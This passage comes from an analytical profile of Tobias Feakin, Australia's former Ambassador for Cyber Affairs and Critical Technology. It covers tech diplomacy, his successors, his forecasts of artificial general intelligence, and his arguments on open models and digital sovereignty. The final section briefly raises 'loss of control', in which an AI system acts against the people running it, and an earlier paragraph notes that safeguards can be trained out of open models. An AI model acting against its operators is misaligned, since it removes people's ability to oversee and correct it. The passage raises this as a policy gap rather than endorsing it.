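Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave evidence after him and agreed that technology was shifting the balance of power. She had read the national AI strategies of the EU countries and found that most did not mention military uses. But she worried that competition between the United States and China could push both countries to field AI before it was ready, including in weapons. This is a real risk of treating technology as a contest, and Feakin leaves it out of his argument.

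Feakin also thought that authoritarian governments were offering other countries "authoritarianism in a box", meaning technology that comes with strict controls and gives the receiving government strong powers to monitor people. Some of it arrived as aid. He named no supplier or customer, and his one case study was about Russia's intelligence services rather than technology offered to other countries. He said the services had missed the internet's power to spread democratic ideas in the early 1990s and then researched how to exploit it.

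If Feakin was right that some governments find these packages attractive, warnings about surveillance won't deter them, because they want the surveillance. Warnings might work better on governments that just want a fast connection soon. DFAT was describing this second group when it wrote that some states may put immediate connectivity ahead of their longer-term security, and it offered them advice on the risks.

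Feakin wanted democracies to be "sharper" on technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, but laws and contracts can make them compulsory, and whoever writes them gains a commercial advantage. Feakin had led an Australian delegation to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and complained of its "mission creep" into technologies it was never set up to handle. He saw a different problem in industry-run bodies, where state-owned companies took part as if they were private, while democratic governments do not tell their companies what to argue for.

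Australia's response was to send more people to standards meetings and work more closely with industry, while keeping standards "commercially driven". These aims conflict somewhat, because a government that defends democratic values in a standards meeting also brings politics into it, even if it has good reasons. The more practical part of the plan was helping other countries take part. Payne announced a partnership with Standards Australia, the national standards body, to train people in Southeast Asia.

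Feakin also told the MPs that a government looking only at national security can miss the economic cost of a decision, "and vice versa". He already chaired a meeting of departments to guard against this, and the strategy made it a formal quarterly group. But a meeting doesn't settle what to do when security and trade conflict, as they did over 5G.

Finally, he told the MPs that technology companies would love a single global set of rules but that this was "simply not going to be the case", and they would have to deal with many governments separately. He cited the EU's data protection law, Australia's online safety rules and Australia's news media bargaining code, which pushes large platforms to pay news publishers. He said the more mature companies admitted that they had been waiting for stronger laws. His government's talks with platforms ranged from friendly to "really quite sharp and difficult",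 particularly over encryption.

Engtoft Larsen explained why the rules would differ by comparing Denmark with California, where she lived. A photograph of a woman's nipple is unremarkable in Denmark but not in California, and the reverse is true of a gun advertisement. She and Feakin still wanted common ground on human rights and the rule of law. This is consistent with his forecast, because countries can share a few principles and write very different laws for companies.

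### Two ways to organise tech diplomacy

Denmark and Australia had similar aims but organised the work differently. Engtoft Larsen had offices in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen and a small one in Beijing. Feakin had no plans to open offices abroad and relied on ordinary diplomats his office trained, with specialists in a few major capitals.

Engtoft Larsen said that being near company headquarters gave Denmark access to the right people when it had urgent problems to raise. These included online videos that could compromise Afghans who had helped Danish forces, and the need to make Denmark's coronavirus passport app readily available. Her staff also learned how companies differ, which she thought they did as much as countries, and passed this on to the ministries writing Danish laws. The drawbacks she mentioned were time zones and offices with different priorities.

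Feakin's case was about reach, since DFAT had posts in 84 countries in 2019–20, far more than any network of tech offices could cover. Besides the regional training sessions, DFAT's academy had taught a cyber curriculum since 2017. He also wanted technology to become a normal part of diplomacy, and a separate corps of experts could make the subject easier for other diplomats to ignore.

The Danish and Australian models overlapped. Denmark had recently built a network of trained staff in its embassies, including those in Nairobi and Mumbai, so it had both offices and reach. Australia gained some of the access it lacked through the Cyber and Tech Retreat, a private meeting it ran jointly with Denmark. The first retreat, held in San Francisco and Silicon Valley in 2019, brought together technology executives, academics and officials from 21 countries.

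Offices near technology companies suit a country that mainly wants to influence those companies. Australia's priority was the governments of the Indo-Pacific, many of which were still choosing their telecommunications suppliers, so its embassies were in the right places. But Feakin evidently felt that Australia had too few specialists, since he told the MPs he was "envious" of Britain's growing number of cyber diplomats abroad.

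Denmark was also more specific about results. Engtoft Larsen worked to a three-year strategy with 21 performance indicators, whereas Australia's action plan had no performance indicators. At least one of the Danish indicators was a digital foreign policy for the whole EU, which Denmark could not deliver alone.

The two ambassadors disagreed good-naturedly about who came first. Engtoft Larsen thought Denmark had appointed the first tech ambassador and Australia the second, and Feakin replied that he "might have been just ahead". The dates support both of them:

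- **10 November 2016:** Australia announces Feakin as Ambassador for Cyber Affairs
- **January 2017:** Feakin starts work
- **2017:** Denmark decides to create its tech ambassador
- **late 2019 or early 2020:** Australia adds critical technology to Feakin's title

Australia therefore had a cyber ambassador before Denmark, and Denmark had the first tech ambassador. iTnews' *Australia's new cyber affairs ambassador sourced from ASD* credits Denmark with pioneering the role of "tech and cyber ambassador" in 2017 and says Australia followed, which is wrong about the cyber role. Feakin pointed out that neither country invented this kind of diplomacy. The diplomat he described as his Russian equivalent had raised the dangers of information technology at the UN in 1998.

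### Departure and successors

Feakin left the role at the end of 2022, a date he gave in a LinkedIn statement. FST Media (2023) also has his term ending in 2022. Sources that give 2023 are probably using the year his successor took over. iTnews called his departure a "retirement", but he retired only from the ambassadorship and founded Protostar Strategy in 2023.

In the same statement, Feakin wrote that "every likeminded country" now had an equivalent position, as did some countries that Australia did not always agree with. "Every" is hard to verify, but other countries had clearly made similar appointments, including the Netherlands and the United States.

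The post then had no permanent holder for almost five months. Three people have held it since:

- **Brendan Dowling**, whose appointment Penny Wong, the foreign minister, announced on 25 May 2023. He came from the Department of Home Affairs, where he ran the Cyber and Critical Technology Coordination Centre, and returned there in mid-August 2025 as a deputy secretary.
- **Hugh Watson**, a DFAT official, who acted as ambassador after Dowling left.
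- **Jessica Hunter**, whose appointment Wong announced on 19 October 2025. She had spent more than 20 years at the Australian Signals Directorate, with postings to its British and American counterparts.

Both permanent successors came from the security side of government, whereas Feakin had come from a think tank. Their backgrounds don't show that the job became narrower. Wong described it in almost the same words each time, as leading Australia's international work on cyber and critical technology and helping the region.

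The main difference between the two announcements is AI. Wong did not mention it in the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2023). In the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025), she called cyber and critical technology foreign policy priorities, "including the rapidly evolving domain of artificial intelligence". But Wong gave Hunter no specific task on AI and told her to follow the 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy abroad.

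## Views on artificial intelligence after leaving office

Feakin launched his consulting firm, Protostar Strategy, in June 2023, according to his profile at Saxton, a speakers' agency. The firm advises on subjects he once handled for the government. He told the McCrary Institute that it helps senior business leaders understand geopolitics and how it affects their decisions about technology.

His Aspen Digital biography lists him as a founding member of the Aspen Institute's Global Cybersecurity Group and a non-executive director of the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian body. He also advises Oxford University's Global Cybersecurity Capacity Centre and a Carnegie Endowment project on cyber security in finance. It is unclear whether he is paid for any of these posts.

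Consultants on geopolitical risk, such as Feakin, get more work when company boards are worried about geopolitics. He was open about this in the interview, saying he would "like to be implanted" where a board thought the risks in its supply chain weren't worth its while. This is a reason to check his claims, but he didn't invent them for clients. He was already telling British MPs in 2021 that technology would decide which countries held power.

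In *Navigating the New Geopolitics of Tech*, a 2024 article for Harvard Business Review, Feakin urged boards to make cyber security part of their technology investment strategy and to consider the ethics of how they use AI. But he told the McCrary Institute that businesses should feel "comfortable in the chaos" of trying new technology, because avoiding it would cost the economy too.

### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

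In an interview on the McCrary Institute's *Cyber Focus*, dated 16 October 2024 in its episode list, Feakin recalled speaking in Melbourne in about 2019 and saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "50 plus years" away. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When he looked into the question again before a more recent talk, he estimated about five years.

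He moved his forecast for AGI from 50 years away (about 2069) to five years away (about 2029). He gave no probability and did not define AGI, so people could easily disagree in 2029 about whether he was right. But AI has advanced so quickly since the interview that five years already looks like a much better guess than 50.

Feakin argued that new technologies, including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and faster connections, speed one another up. For example, AI that helps engineers design better chips makes it easier to train the next generation of AI. The argument is plausible for AI and chips, but much less so for quantum computing, which played no significant part in the progress between his two forecasts.

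Technologies were also speeding one another up in 2019, so this can't be the whole reason he changed his mind. A likelier cause is generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. Feakin said it had "caught everyone's imagination", and ChatGPT appeared three years after the Melbourne talk. He deserves some credit for volunteering the old forecast, especially in an interview where he said his strength was seeing where things are going "a little bit before others do".

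### Leading the race and setting limits

Feakin told the McCrary Institute that from a state's perspective "you must be leading the development of those technologies", all the way to the finished product. He said countries that did so would be among this century's leading powers. He approved of governments spending more and intervening more directly in markets, though he wasn't asking them to build AI themselves.

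His main example was American policy on semiconductors, which combined large investments in chip factories with restrictions on what China could buy. He called it one of the most successful supply chain policies since at least the end of the Cold War, and thought it had created a lead of about five years. He also warned that the restrictions would push Chinese companies to innovate faster. He recalled the "quite lazy" assumption among analysts in the early 2010s that China would not know what to do with the intellectual property it stole.

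The warning has held up well. Three months after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Feakin's five-year figure was for chips and may still be right, but a long lead in chips has not produced an equally long lead in AI.

On regulation, Feakin believes in "setting left and right of arc" and giving developers space in between. In the military, the phrase refers to how far to each side a soldier may fire. A government would fix the outer limits, including the values it expects technology to respect, and leave the rest to developers. Officials would not have to understand and approve every product.

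Deciding where to set the limits is difficult. Feakin had just said that even the developers "have no idea" where the technology will end up, and that governments are not good at getting ahead of it. He gave no example of something he would forbid. A government that believes it must win a race also has a strong incentive to set very loose limits.

### The Aspen Digital essay

Feakin made a longer argument in *A.I. Geopolitics Beyond the U.S.-China Rivalry*, an essay for Aspen Digital. He must have written it between February and July 2025, since he mentions that February's AI summit in Paris and treats the American AI action plan, which came out in July, as still to come. The argument has four steps:

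1. The countries of the "Global South", in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, will help decide how AI develops.
2. Chinese companies sell these countries cheap, ready-made AI, which makes them dependent on China.
3. The United States is withdrawing from technology diplomacy and offers them no good alternative.
4. It should therefore fund open-source AI and support "strategic AI autonomy", meaning that countries can choose among several trusted suppliers without cutting themselves off from foreign technology.

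Feakin probably overstates how much influence the Global South has. He points out that it has about 85% of the world's people and a majority in international bodies, but neither provides the chips and money that the leading models require. He concedes that many of these countries are still "tech takers". His better examples are of AI adapted to local needs, such as a Google system for detecting tuberculosis that uses African medical data, and SEA-LION, a project to build models for Southeast Asian languages.

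These countries do have power as customers, because their choices help decide whose technology becomes standard. AI Singapore, which runs the SEA-LION project, made such a choice in November 2025, when it released a version built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore is rich, so Chinese models evidently offer more than a low price.

### Dependence on China

One of the two quite different Chinese products Feakin describes is a complete system of cloud computing, data centres, surveillance cameras and the software to run them, often supplied through the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad. He thinks these systems can give Chinese companies access to sensitive data, shape the customer's regulations and leave its government open to pressure from Beijing. China also provides training and research centres, but he thinks it mostly teaches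 people to use Chinese technology.

The other product is the open model, like those from DeepSeek. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and modify it, and the developer can't switch it off or see what people type into it. Feakin says open American models would make poorer countries less dependent on foreign suppliers, but open Chinese models should do much the same. Users would still depend on suppliers for chips and perhaps on the developer for its next version, and a Chinese model may also reflect Chinese censorship. But this gives a supplier much less power over a country than owning its data centres would.

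The distinction also matters for security. Australia banned DeepSeek from all federal government systems and devices over security and privacy concerns (University of Sydney, *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices*, 2025). Those concerns are most serious when users send their data to a company in China. Running a downloaded model on a computer in Canberra avoids this, though the model could still contain hidden flaws.

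### Whether the United States is withdrawing

Feakin cited two pieces of evidence for an American withdrawal: the Trump administration's cuts to USAID, the foreign aid agency, and its refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement, which Britain also refused to sign. Later events partly support him. The American equivalent of his old job was vacant from the start of Trump's term until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady in August 2026, according to Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*. In the meantime, the State Department split the ambassador's bureau into three and cut its staff.

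The United States, however, has been pushing hard on AI itself. *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider...*, a May 2025 commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, described Washington and large American companies as trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. The July action plan promised to export American AI to friendly countries and encouraged open models, partly for the reasons Feakin had given. The State Department has also sought new partnerships on energy, minerals and infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, discussed them with the investor Joe Lonsdale in Lonsdale's *Jacob Helberg on Pax Silica & the New Global Order*.

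The United States has pulled back from aid and international agreements while trying harder to sell its technology. A country with little money and no important minerals may still see this as withdrawal.

### The case for and against open American models

With USAID cut back, Feakin proposed using agencies closer to Trump's priorities. He suggested that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military research agency, could fund open-source research, and that American development and export banks could pay for infrastructure abroad. He also proposed American cloud platforms for poorer countries.

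The cloud platforms fit badly with his aim of autonomy, because their operators can cut off users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, one of which had been public for only two days, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Feakin's essay is mostly about the danger of depending on China, but a foreign ministry that relied on an American model could also lose it suddenly, which strengthens his case for open models and weakens his case for American clouds.

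The best argument against Feakin's case for openness is about security. He concedes in one sentence that openness creates "vulnerabilities to adversarial exploitation" and makes responsible deployment harder, but the risks go further. Developers cannot recall an open model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards with some further training. Those users would include the state hackers and ransomware groups that Feakin spent six years trying to deter. The United States would also be giving China the results of research that US chip restrictions are supposed to slow down. Feakin wants export controls to "balance openness with security", but does not say what that balance should be.

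Keeping an American model closed achieves little if people can already download an equally capable Chinese one. Feakin's proposal is therefore convincing for models up to that level of capability, but harder to defend for more capable ones. Under the proposal, poorer countries would get good AI but would still depend on American or Chinese companies for the best.

### Data sovereignty and digital sovereignty

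Data sovereignty is the idea that a state should control the data produced within its borders, often by making companies store it there. Feakin told the McCrary Institute that he had spent a "disproportionate amount" of his time "fighting that language" at the UN and elsewhere. He did not explain why, but Australia was promoting an open internet, and a government can use control over data to censor and monitor its citizens. By 2024 Western governments were using the term themselves, which Feakin called "fair enough".

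In the Aspen essay he is sympathetic to "digital sovereignty", which he connects with the risks of relying too much on foreign AI providers. The two positions are partly compatible, because a person can want countries to have a choice of suppliers and still object when a government restricts the movement of data.

But this doesn't fully explain the change. In the essay Feakin also credits Brazil with promoting "data sovereignty" in UNESCO's guidelines on AI ethics. Members of the UN agency adopted those guidelines in November 2021, when Feakin was still ambassador and, by his own account, opposing such language at the UN. He seems to have changed his mind, or at least given up an argument he had lost.

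He had some reason to do so. In the interview he said that Western governments had expected market forces to make companies manage their risks, but this had not happened as much as they hoped. Many companies still did not know who supplied their suppliers. Australia had also based its 5G decision on the idea that it matters which government can give a supplier orders, which is a form of sovereignty, even though its ambassador argued against using the word.

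In *AI in Australia's interests*, Kim and Brown (2026) interpreted a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as a turn towards "sovereign AI capability", and warned that relying on overseas providers left Australia exposed. Later that month, assistant minister Andrew Charlton argued that Australia should use its data centre boom to take on more valuable parts of the AI business (ASPI, 2026).

Feakin hasn't explained how to support sovereignty without helping governments that want to control their own people. A law that keeps data in the country can protect citizens from foreign intelligence services while exposing them to their own country's.

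### AI safety

Technical AI safety is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Feakin does not discuss it in the McCrary interview or the Aspen essay, which seems to be his latest substantial public statement on AI. He comes closest when he says that he recently watched *Terminator 2* and that people always bring it up when they talk about AGI and machines killing everyone. He used the film to introduce his forecasts and did not say whether he shared the fear.

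In the essay, he wants the United States to lead in "safe AI development" but does not say what would make a system safe. The dangers he describes are surveillance, stolen data, foreign pressure and hostile use of open models. These are all things people do with AI, and they do not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it.

Feakin's silence on loss of control leaves a gap in his argument. He expects AGI within about five years and wants democratic countries to lead, but who builds it first matters much less if nobody can control it. His silence doesn't show that he thinks loss of control is unlikely or unimportant.
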